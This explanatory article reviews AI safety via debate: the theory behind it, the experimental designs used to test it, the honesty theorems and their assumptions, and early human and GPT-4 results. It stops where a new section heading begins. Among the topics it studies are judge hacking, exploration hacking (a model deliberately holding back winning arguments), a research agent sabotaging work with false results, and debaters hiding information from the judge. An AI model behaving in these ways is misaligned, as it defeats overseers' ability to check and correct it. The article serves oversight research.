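# Do experiments with AI debate bear out the theory that debate rewards honesty?

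## What is a debate experiment, and what does it measure?

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards each system for winning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Since then, researchers have tried it with human debaters, with language models only prompted to argue, and with models trained to win.

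Debate is meant to address a weakness in the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. A rater without a physics degree cannot mark a graduate-level physics solution, and few raters have time to retrace the reasoning in a long policy report. Giving accurate feedback to a system that knows more or reasons better than its supervisor is a problem researchers call scalable oversight.

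### The 2018 proposal

In the debate game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, though the answers may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge then reads the exchange and names a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a public summary of the paper, compares the judge with a jury hearing expert witnesses.

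Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge has now changed sides twice, each time because one debater had a motive to raise a fact that hurt the other's case. The debate continues until one debater can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

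This exchange follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments, so neither debater lists the beaches of Bali or the summer temperatures in Alaska. A debater who jumps to another branch (Hawaii, say) loses, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. A short debate can therefore stand in for a very long argument, but only if both debaters choose their strongest move at every turn.

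The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater with a false answer loses to an opponent who can expose it, and a model that plays many such games should learn to give true answers. Idealised versions of the game have honesty guarantees, which are theorems that, under stated assumptions, honest play wins or is the equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own). Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test with actual models and judges.

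Debate in this sense is mainly a way to train a model, and secondarily a way to question one. Training uses self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs do. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a single model to play two roles under different prompts. As Alice, it solves a mathematics problem; as Bob, it criticises the solution. A smaller model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The training algorithm then makes each role's higher-reward outputs more likely.

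In a post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they drop the debate after training and use only Alice's first response at deployment. They accept that Bob may lie, as long as the pressure from him makes Alice's first answers correct.

### The choices that separate the experiments

Debate is meant for questions that nobody can answer, but experimenters can only check whether it leads a judge to the truth if they already know the answers. The usual solution is sandwiching, which Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Researchers choose questions with known answers and a judge who cannot answer them unaided, then test whether debate brings the judge closer to expert level. They give the debaters an advantage over the judge in different ways, and a result under one design may not hold under another.

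Human judges are closest to the original proposal, but they are slow. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, collected 6,476 human judgements, which took annotators over a thousand hours. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models as judges and could cover nine tasks with about five million model calls. Whether human or model, the judge normally stays fixed while the debaters train. Irving and colleagues argued that training judge and debaters together would make a bad test, because it assumes access to the right answers, which the method is supposed to do without. Anthropic, the AI company, described an exception in a 2023 progress update, a framework that trains judge and debaters simultaneously and lets a debate end undecided.

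A second choice is what the judge can see. In a hidden-text setting, the debaters read a source that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues suggested using this difference in knowledge as a stand-in for superior intelligence. In their own first test, the debaters saw a whole handwritten digit and the judge saw only four or six of its pixels. The alternative is to use a weaker model as the judge and show it everything. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that the gap between debaters and judge should ideally come from differences in capability, such as mathematical or logical reasoning, because superhuman systems would differ from people in those respects too. But Khan and colleagues noticed that a judge who can see the whole problem may rely on its own opinion and disregard the debate.

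Debate experiments also differ in who picks the answers. In the 2018 proposal the debaters do, and neither has to lie. Most of the early experiments instead assigned sides, with one debater defending the correct answer and the other a false one. The reasoning was that if the honest side beats any liar, honesty must be the best strategy, and a model trained to play well would find it. But a model trained with assigned sides practises defending something false half the time. Several studies from 2026 use a proposer, which gives its own answer, and a critic, which assesses or attacks it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used this design to produce reward labels for code and logic problems.

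The last choice is how to make debaters good at winning. Prompting is the easiest option, but it tests the theory only indirectly. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that the theory predicts accurate supervision only from debaters that have finished training against the judge. Best-of-N goes further by having the model draft N candidate arguments and entering only the one that a scoring model rates highest. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that used best-of-N as a proxy for training in 2026, calculated how strongly it selects. If K answers are ranked from worst (1) to best (K), best-of-N picks the answer of rank r with probability (r/K)^N − ((r−1)/K)^N. In a pool of 50, the chance of picking the top answer rises from 2% with one draw to about 18% with ten. Best-of-N cannot reproduce learning that carries over from one question to the next, such as learning a trick that works on the judge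 every time.

Training in the strict sense changes the model's weights. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first trained a model to imitate existing debate transcripts. They then generated pairs of speeches for the same side of a question and trained the model to prefer whichever speech left the judge more confident in that side. Kenton and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model directly for the verdicts it obtains.

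| Study | Judge | Source of the gap | Answers | Debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | Hidden text | Assigned sides | People; prompted GPT-4 |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People and models | Hidden text | Assigned sides | Prompted models, best-of-N |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Models | Hidden text on some tasks, weaker judge on others | Assigned sides, plus a variant with free choice | Prompted models |
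| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Model | Hidden text | Assigned sides | Trained models |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Models | Weaker judge | Proposer and critic | Prompted models |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Models | Weaker judge | Proposer and critic | Best-of-N |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Model | Weaker judge | Proposer and critic | Trained model |

### QuALITY

Most of the early studies take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test whether language models can understand long texts. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Hired writers read each text in full and wrote the questions. Five people then tried each question with 45 seconds to skim the text and choose an answer, while others answered with no time limit. The HARD subset, about half the total,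 consists of questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong. On a sample of that subset, the majority answer of new readers with unlimited time was correct 89.1% of the time, so most of these questions can be answered given enough time.

Debate experiments keep two of the four answer options, the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting. Researchers favour old science fiction stories as the texts. A judge cannot know what happens in an obscure invented story, and in Michael and colleagues' debates, 91% of judges' initial probability estimates were between 45% and 55%. A long story also contains passages that debaters on either side can quote. This matters because Khan and colleagues found that, on other datasets, language models tend to concede when told to defend a falsehood.

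In one debate from Arnesen and colleagues, the question is why a family is travelling through space together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a character's plan to build up a community and have many children. The other says they are after money, and quotes the grandfather complaining that his relatives are waiting to gobble up his hundred million dollars. Software checks both quotations against the story and marks them as verified, since otherwise a debater could make up a plot. The judge has to decide which quotation answers the question.

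Michael and colleagues let judges question the debaters and stop whenever they liked. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge requested another round. Because the score is logarithmic, judges maximize their expected score by reporting their actual degree of belief. The small penalty per round discourages them from extracting the whole story.

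### Consultancy

Suppose judges in such an experiment get 80% of the questions right, when guessing would give 50%. They might have done as well with no opposing debater, because of the quotations they read from the story. To find out whether the opponent helped, the experiment also has to measure how well judges do without one.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. A coin flip assigns a single consultant, either an AI system or a person, to argue for the correct answer or an incorrect one. The judge can ask questions, but there is no opponent. The consultant gets double the space per turn, so the judge may see as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. A judge who believes every consultant is right 50% of the time. A judge who believes 90% of the honest consultants and 40% of the dishonest ones is right in 90% of the first group and 60% of the second,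 which averages to 75%.

The inventors of consultancy meant it as a worst case of RLHF, where one system tries to please a rater who cannot check it. It is rather harsh, since a real assistant would presumably be right more than half the time, and Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. If debate beats it, two opposed advisers are better than one who lies half the time, but the judge might have done as well alone. The 2024 study therefore also measured judges with no help and, on the hidden-text tasks, judges who could read the whole article. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges stated their beliefs before the debate began, so that prior knowledge would not be mistaken for an effect of the arguments.

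Arnesen and colleagues also made the comparison tougher by using double consultancy. The judge reads two consultants' arguments side by side, one for each answer, but neither consultant has seen what the other wrote. Any remaining advantage for debate must then come from rebuttal. When researchers train a proposer against a critic, the equivalent comparison is a proposer that faces the same judge without the critic.

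### Scoring the debaters

Many of these studies test whether judges do better as debaters get stronger, which requires a measure of strength. The simplest is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, the debaters argue each question twice, swapping sides, and the experimenter averages the results. A debater that beats an opponent 80% of the time with the correct answer and 40% with the wrong one has a win rate of 60% against that opponent.

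Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, put many debaters on one scale. They are the numbers that best fit the rule that a debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). A lead of 70 points corresponds to winning 60% of the time, and 400 points to about 91%. The calculation doesn't use the right answers, so the rating measures only persuasiveness, which is what training on verdicts would reward. Khan and colleagues also rate each debater separately on correct and incorrect answers, and the difference shows how much arguing for the correct answer helps.

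They advise against using judge accuracy to measure a debater's skill, because a debater that gives up whenever it is assigned the wrong answer produces high judge accuracy. When they measure accuracy, each debater faces a copy of itself, so the judge can't reach the correct verdict just because the better debater was assigned the correct answer.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's own answers that are correct, whatever the judge decides. When debaters are assigned sides, nobody proposes an answer, so only judge accuracy can be measured, and the early studies report that. Their implicit argument is that more accurate verdicts produce better rewards, and that better rewards produce a better model. Michael's talk identifies that last step as missing, because the experiments had made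 supervisors more accurate, while the aim was to make models more accurate. Arcadia Alignment also treats proposer accuracy as the measure that matters.

The two can move in opposite directions. Take 100 questions, with invented numbers:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers: accepted / rejected | 50 / 10 | 50 / 30 |
| Wrong answers: accepted / rejected | 20 / 20 | 10 / 10 |
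| Proposer accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Judge accuracy | 70% | 60% |

The proposer has improved by 20 points and the judge has got worse by 10, perhaps because the critic has learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. The proposer can keep improving because the judge still accepts 62.5% of correct answers and only 50% of wrong ones, so correct answers get more reward on average. If that gap closed, the reward would stop favouring correct answers.

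Accuracy can also overstate a judge's skill. When a proposer is right 95% of the time, a judge who approves everything is 95% accurate without contributing anything. The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues therefore measures the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the example above, the coefficient falls from 0.36 to 0.10.

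## What do the theorems promise, and what should experiments then show?

The honesty guarantees apply to an idealised debate game in which the judge is an algorithm and the debaters play perfectly, simplifications that make it possible to prove which side wins. The proofs also show what must be true of real debaters and judges before we can expect the same result.

### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that takes a question and some statements and outputs yes or no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists roughly define feasible computation this way, and here it represents what a judge can work out. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

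On its own, H can answer the yes-or-no questions in the class P, the questions that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If one debater, Alice, may show H evidence x, H can also answer questions in NP, the class where a yes answer has a proof that is quick to check. A completed sudoku is such a proof, hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may then reply with a statement y, Alice wins if there is some x that makes H output yes whichever y Bob chooses. In symbols this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each extra turn adds another ∃ or ∀.

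The theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then each of these problems has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

The proof is only two sentences long because complexity theorists had already shown that one can write any PSPACE problem as a formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), with polynomially many turns and a polynomial-time H. If ∃ is read as "Alice has a move" and ∀ as "whatever Bob does", the formula is true exactly when Alice can force a win. So with perfect play, Alice wins if the right answer is yes, and Bob wins if it is no.

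Deciding who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns is a problem in PSPACE. Two expert debaters can settle it by playing the game, and a novice who knows the rules can count the score.

The theorem allows a judge built for each problem, but experimenters have to use existing people and language models as judges. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

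### Adding up four numbers

A small sum shows why the liar loses. Alice has to state the total of 17 + 25 + 31 + 9, which is 82, and she claims 92. The rules also require her to state the total of each half of the list. Her two totals must add up to 92, or the judge will notice, but the true totals are 42 and 40, so at least one of hers must be false.

Suppose Alice says the halves add up to 42 and 50. Bob has done the sums himself and points to the 50. The judge adds 31 and 9, gets 40, and gives Bob the win without looking at 17 or 25. Alice could have split the error between the halves by saying 47 and 45, but Bob could still have pointed to a false half. If she had opened with the true total, 82, and given the true halves, Bob would have lost whichever half he challenged.

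A judge could add four numbers without help, but the method also works for a list of about a million. Twenty rounds of halving narrow the dispute to a single number, and in each round the judge only has to check that Alice's two halves add up to the disputed total. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the primes of up to n bits. Alice states how many there are in each half of the range, Bob says which figure is false, and after n rounds the judge checks whether a single number is prime.

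The prime-counting example also shows how much the proof assumes. Alice has to know the count, and Bob has to know which half is wrong. The best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 2^100 for 200-bit numbers, far more than any computer could carry out.

### Debate with limited computing power

An honest debater that could win only by searching through every possible solution would be no use in training, since no model could learn to do it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) addressed this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They also changed the theory to represent human judgement as a black box, meaning that people can be asked questions and will answer, but there is no formula behind their answers to inspect.

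Suppose that working out an answer takes T steps, and that many of the steps need a human opinion. A supervisor who trusted nothing would have to check up to T opinions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a much cheaper procedure:

1. Alice writes out every step of the work.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, putting at most one question to a person. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is not.

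In the sum, Alice writes three lines, 17 + 25 = 42, 31 + 9 = 50 and 42 + 50 = 92. Bob points to the second line, and the judge checks it by adding 31 and 9.

The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, not much more than the T steps needed to solve the problem. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T becomes. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power, which gives a precise meaning to the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the final answer is false, at least one line is wrong, and an honest Bob can find it by redoing the work. If every line is right, a dishonest Bob has no error to find, however much computing power he has.

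People disagree about many judgements, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to random answers. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one of its instructions is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. For each study, Alice estimates the probability that a human rater would find such a flaw, say 3/4. She and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers combined determine whether she treats the study as flawed, so neither debater can steer the result. If Bob thinks 3/4 is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then asks many raters whether the study has such a flaw and compares their answers with Alice's estimate.

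With random judgements, the honest side no longer wins every time, but it wins at least 3/5 of the time against any opponent. Taking the majority verdict of repeated debates improves its odds. If the honest side wins each debate with probability 0.6, it wins a majority of 101 independent debates about 98% of the time.

This version works only if small errors do not build up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this risk with a number K. If none of the individual probabilities shifts by more than δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × δ. Small errors do little harm when the question is what share of 1,000 people say yes, because one mistaken reply barely changes the share. But they make it hopeless to ask whether the number of yeses is odd, since a single mistaken reply reverses the answer.

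The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with T. Even at K = 1, with the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million answers to settle one disputed estimate. A tighter proof might reduce that number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised the theorem in Lean 4, software that checks proofs, using a slightly different protocol and different constants.

### Why the protocol needs an opponent

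A well-known result in complexity theory shows that a single untrusted adviser can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, if the judge asks suitable questions. The method needs an exact mathematical description of every step. It fails when some steps are black-box judgements, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, but adding a second adviser to debate the first restores the guarantee.

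Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, examined how much one adviser can do in that setting. No single-adviser method works for every computation. Suppose an answer rests on 1,000 human judgements, and changing any one of them would reverse it. If the adviser misreports one, a judge who checks 100 at random has only a 10% chance of finding the error, whereas an opponent would point it out.

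An opponent is indispensable for fragile computations, where a few errors can change the answer, but optional for some others. If it takes at least 50 false reports out of 1,000 to reverse the result, a judge who checks 100 at random will miss all the false ones less than 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues build this idea into a full protocol for robust computations, in which a small share of wrong judgements does not alter the output. They have another protocol for judgements that follow a simple algebraic pattern (a polynomial of low degree). They argue that anything based on human opinion ought to be robust, because people make mistakes.

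### How little the judge has to read

Even if a judge checks only one step, someone has to find that step in a transcript that may be very long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict.

They first treat a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate that he says is wrong. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to identify that gate and three more for its output and two inputs, for a total of log₂ s + 3. For a circuit with a million gates, that is 23 bits.

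The same trick works on the judge's reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the computation that the judge would have done to reach a verdict, Bob points to an error in it, and the judge checks only that spot. So for any problem that debate can decide with a polynomial-time judge, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. The exact class of these problems is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with an extra hint for each input length. No protocol can do much better, because a question whose answer depends on every bit of the input requires at least log₂ n bits.

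The paper gives a lower limit of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. The upper limit depends on the size of the computation. For a circuit with a trillion gates it would be 43, which is still tiny compared with the size of the input.

But the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it measures what the judge reads in bits, whereas people read sentences. Irving and colleagues had already warned that people who see only a small window of a long debate may judge it less reliably. One open question in the 2026 paper is whether debates between language models come anywhere near logarithmic scaling.

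### What the proofs take for granted

All of this depends on the judge being right about the smallest claims. If the judge believes that 31 + 9 is 50, Alice's false total stands. The 2018 theorem assumes a judge who never errs. In the version with random judgements, individual raters may differ, but the right answer is defined as the one that follows from their combined answers, so a false belief that most raters share counts as true. The theorem guarantees the conclusion that people would have reached by checking every step, and systematic errors in their judgement would carry over into it.

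The debaters also have to play nearly as well as possible. If Bob fails to notice the false half, the lie succeeds. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would miss some arguments without trying to mislead anyone, but admitted this was "far from a solid argument". They also wanted debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side can be weaker as long as it can redo the work.

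In the proofs, one debater argues for yes and the other for no, and the one arguing for the true answer has a winning strategy. This gives a debater a reason to be truthful only if it can choose its side, as in the 2018 proposal. Alice can then win by opening with the correct answer, 82. If the rules make her defend 92, the best she can do is put the error where Bob is least likely to look, and practice will make her better at hiding it.

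Finally, the reasoning has to break down into steps that a person can check. Sums break down easily, but a language model may rely on a hunch that it learned from billions of documents, which is reliable but hard to break down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post by members of the doubly-efficient debate team, discusses this case. In principle a checkable version of the reasoning exists, because the model and the person are both doing computations, but it may be far too long to write out. If the model takes 10,000 steps and the checkable version takes the cube of that, the transcript has a trillion lines. Debaters can try to split the problem into large claims and examine only some of them, but this can produce obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the flaw.

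Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed the protocol for random judgements, in which the judge accepts any estimate that is close enough to the truth. A debater can shift its estimates within that margin and still win. In their model, these shifts carry information about some other matter, and the amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater could use the same freedom to influence the judge's beliefs about matters that were never in dispute.

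### From a theorem to a trained model

A theorem can establish that a winning honest strategy exists, but a developer needs to know that a particular model has learned it and will keep using it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true to get from the theorem to that conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a specific use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The paper defines honesty as giving correct answers and divides the argument into four claims.

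| Claim | What it depends on | Evidence available or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the model close to the best equilibrium of the debate game | Models of realistic size can play that equilibrium; training has settled down; it has not settled on something worse; the model has not held back good arguments | A proof for the first point and flattening rewards for the second; only weak evidence for the third; no reliable method yet for the last |
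| At that equilibrium the model is nearly always correct | Debate gives the same result as examining every possible argument; that examination would find the truth; human judges have limited systematic error; small errors do not change the outcome | A proof for the first point; theoretical arguments for the second; trial debates on questions with known answers for the third; nothing yet for the last |
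| The model does not become less accurate in use | Debate training continues after deployment | Checks that the retraining is frequent enough |
| The remaining errors are tolerable | Serious harm would take many bad actions | Analysis of how sabotage could happen |

The honesty guarantees apply mainly to part of the second claim. They connect the result of one debate with the result of examining the whole tree of arguments, but they don't establish that the whole tree leads to the truth. Buhl and colleagues suggest that research taste, for instance, may be hard to defend through a chain of explicit arguments. A dishonest debater might also define a term differently in different parts of an argument, which a judge who sees only the last step would miss.

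The first claim is about training. Rewards that have stopped rising show that training has settled somewhere, but the debaters can be stuck where neither gains from a small change, though both would play differently after a large one. A model might even avoid certain winning arguments on purpose so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. If Bob could expose a flaw in Alice's work but never does, the rewards look stable and the flaw goes unpunished. Buhl and colleagues list ways to detect this, such as training Bob further while Alice stays fixed and seeing whether her reward drops, but they describe the lack of a dependable method as a major gap.

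The last two claims allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. In an invented example, an agent takes 500 actions between resets and gets 1% of them wrong, or about five. If ruining a research project took fifty well-placed errors, five might be acceptable. The argument fails where a single bad action could do great harm, so Buhl and colleagues restrict their main case to low-stakes settings. They conclude that the case is "not strong with current techniques".

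Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied the gap between a winning strategy existing and debaters learning it. Their debaters do not know how the judge decides and have to find out from the verdicts. In one small example, a proposer repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question and supports its answer with one of two arguments. If it uses the good argument, the judge reaches the right verdict whatever the opponent replies, but if it uses the bad one, the judge adopts the answer in the opponent's reply.

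The proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument with probability 1/4. If the opponent agrees with the proposer, the judge approves, so the proposer has no reason to change and stays wrong in every later round. On average, then, the proposer is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds, although a winning honest strategy was available from the start.

An opponent that agrees with a wrong answer is playing badly. This counts as optimal here only because the opponent is scored by its worst possible result. In the worst case, the proposer is always right, so the opponent loses whatever it does. When Lechner and colleagues instead score debaters by regret, which counts only the losses they could have avoided, the opponent contradicts every answer. The expected number of wrong answers over the whole run then falls to at most 1.5. The example is therefore more a warning about how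 to reward the opponent than an argument against debate.

Another of their examples, which is harder to explain away, shows that debaters that minimise regret can still produce wrong answers in half the rounds, while two debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake. They also prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more wrong answers.

### Five predictions

Experiments can show whether language models and their judges are enough like the idealised debaters and judges in the theorems for the conclusions to carry over, though they can't refute the theorems themselves. If they are similar enough, five things should happen.

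1. **The truthful side wins more than half the time on each question, against the best opponent.** This is a lenient standard, because in the deterministic theorems the truthful side always wins. The words "on each question" matter. Suppose the truthful side wins 85% of debates on 90 questions and 20% on another ten. Its average is a healthy 78.5%, but on those ten questions training would reward the false answer. Not every protocol guarantees this much. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain that an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, secures honesty only on average across questions, whereas theirs secures it on each one. The opponent matters as well. Nobody can test every liar, so a result is only as good as the search for a strong one.

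2. **The advantage survives more skill and more optimisation on both sides.** The proofs allow the dishonest debater to be as clever as it likes, so the truthful side should still be ahead when both have trained for a long time or picked their best arguments from many drafts. If its lead shrinks to nothing as the debaters improve, the early lead came from clumsy lying. The theorems describe the end of this process, and whether they also imply steady improvement along the way is a separate question.

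3. **Debaters that are free to choose their answers move towards correct ones.** This is what debate is for, and it goes beyond the theorems, because training has to find the honest strategy. Experiments with assigned sides cannot test it. Proposer accuracy has to rise, and by more than it would without an opponent.

4. **Persuasion without an opponent lacks this property.** A consultant that becomes more persuasive should become more persuasive for false answers too, with no general tendency for the truth to come out ahead. There are exceptions. One adviser is enough when a single piece of evidence settles the question, as in NP, and Chen and colleagues' robust computations are another case. In a hidden-text setting, one well-chosen quotation may be all the judge needs. Good results for consultancy on such questions would therefore not count against the theory. The comparison is most informative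 when an argument looks convincing until someone answers it.

5. **The advantage holds when both sides have equal compute.** In doubly-efficient debate the honest side needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and it wins even against an opponent with far more. With equal budgets it should win comfortably. If constructing a false argument costs less than finding the flaw in it, the liar can win at equal compute, and the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie fails for that kind of question. A fair test gives both debaters the same model and the same number of attempts. A truthful debater that wins only with a larger budget has not passed it.

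## Does debate help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

The first debate experiments on QuALITY found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to each question about a story. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets copied from the story. When a judge picked a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect, because a false answer is harder to defend.

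The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds with the full story. Sometimes they saw only the story, sometimes the snippets too, and sometimes both the snippets and the arguments. They did best with the snippets and no arguments. On the half of the questions where the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. In a later survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

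The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they had no chance to rebut them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per judgement. They used only the 16 judges who had done best in a pilot. The judges answered 72.2% of questions correctly with the arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% with only the story and snippets, a difference that was not statistically significant. When a new scoring rule penalised mistakes more heavily, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no difference.

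In both experiments, judges could skim the story. Michael and colleagues suspected that the judges had learned more from skimming than from the debaters. They also thought that a debate with a fixed last turn puts too little pressure on a liar, who knows when the replies will stop. Their own design therefore hid the story from the judge and let the judge decide when to end the debate.

### People debating people

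Nineteen people took part between February and August 2023, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. All of them could debate or judge, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story. The 413 sessions included 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people. In the other 87 debates and 76 consultancies, GPT-4 argued and a person judged.

When people did the arguing, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). With samples this small, the true gap could plausibly be anything from about zero to 20 points. The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, after months of debates, and the mix of participants had changed by then.

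Judges needed less evidence in debates than in consultancies. They ended debates after an average of 2.7 rounds, having seen 3.5% of the story, and consultancies after 4.0 rounds, having seen 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone consultant has to rely on quotations because nobody contests the claims. In a debate, a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent cannot refute it. This is close to the mechanism in the theory, though the experiment did not isolate it.

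The same result appears in the judge's score, log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of rounds. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for consultancies. Judges would have scored higher on average by answering 50% immediately than by listening to a human consultant, mainly because they were sometimes confident in a wrong answer and lost points for the extra rounds.

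Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after debates, differing by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 17 after consultancies. But even in debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. If such verdicts were used as training rewards, some false answers would earn nearly the full reward.

Michael and colleagues then read through the judges' mistakes, about 25 in each condition. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence. They expect the first problem to become more common as AI systems become more skilled, and the second to become less common. That is reasonable but incomplete, because dishonest debaters would improve too, and readers can't easily tell from a transcript when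 a liar has missed a better lie. A third of the mistaken debates went wrong because the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply.

### GPT-4 takes the debaters' place

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Judges also rated it much worse than the humans at responding to its opponent.

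Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 lied so clumsily that judges could tell, while an honest consultant could never fully dispel the suspicion that it was lying. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. So judges did well with GPT-4 consultants because the model was bad at deceiving them, and a stronger model can't be relied on to share that weakness.

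When people argued instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. This was the first hint that more skilled arguers might make judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. However, the comparison covers only two kinds of debater, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill.

### Better AI debaters

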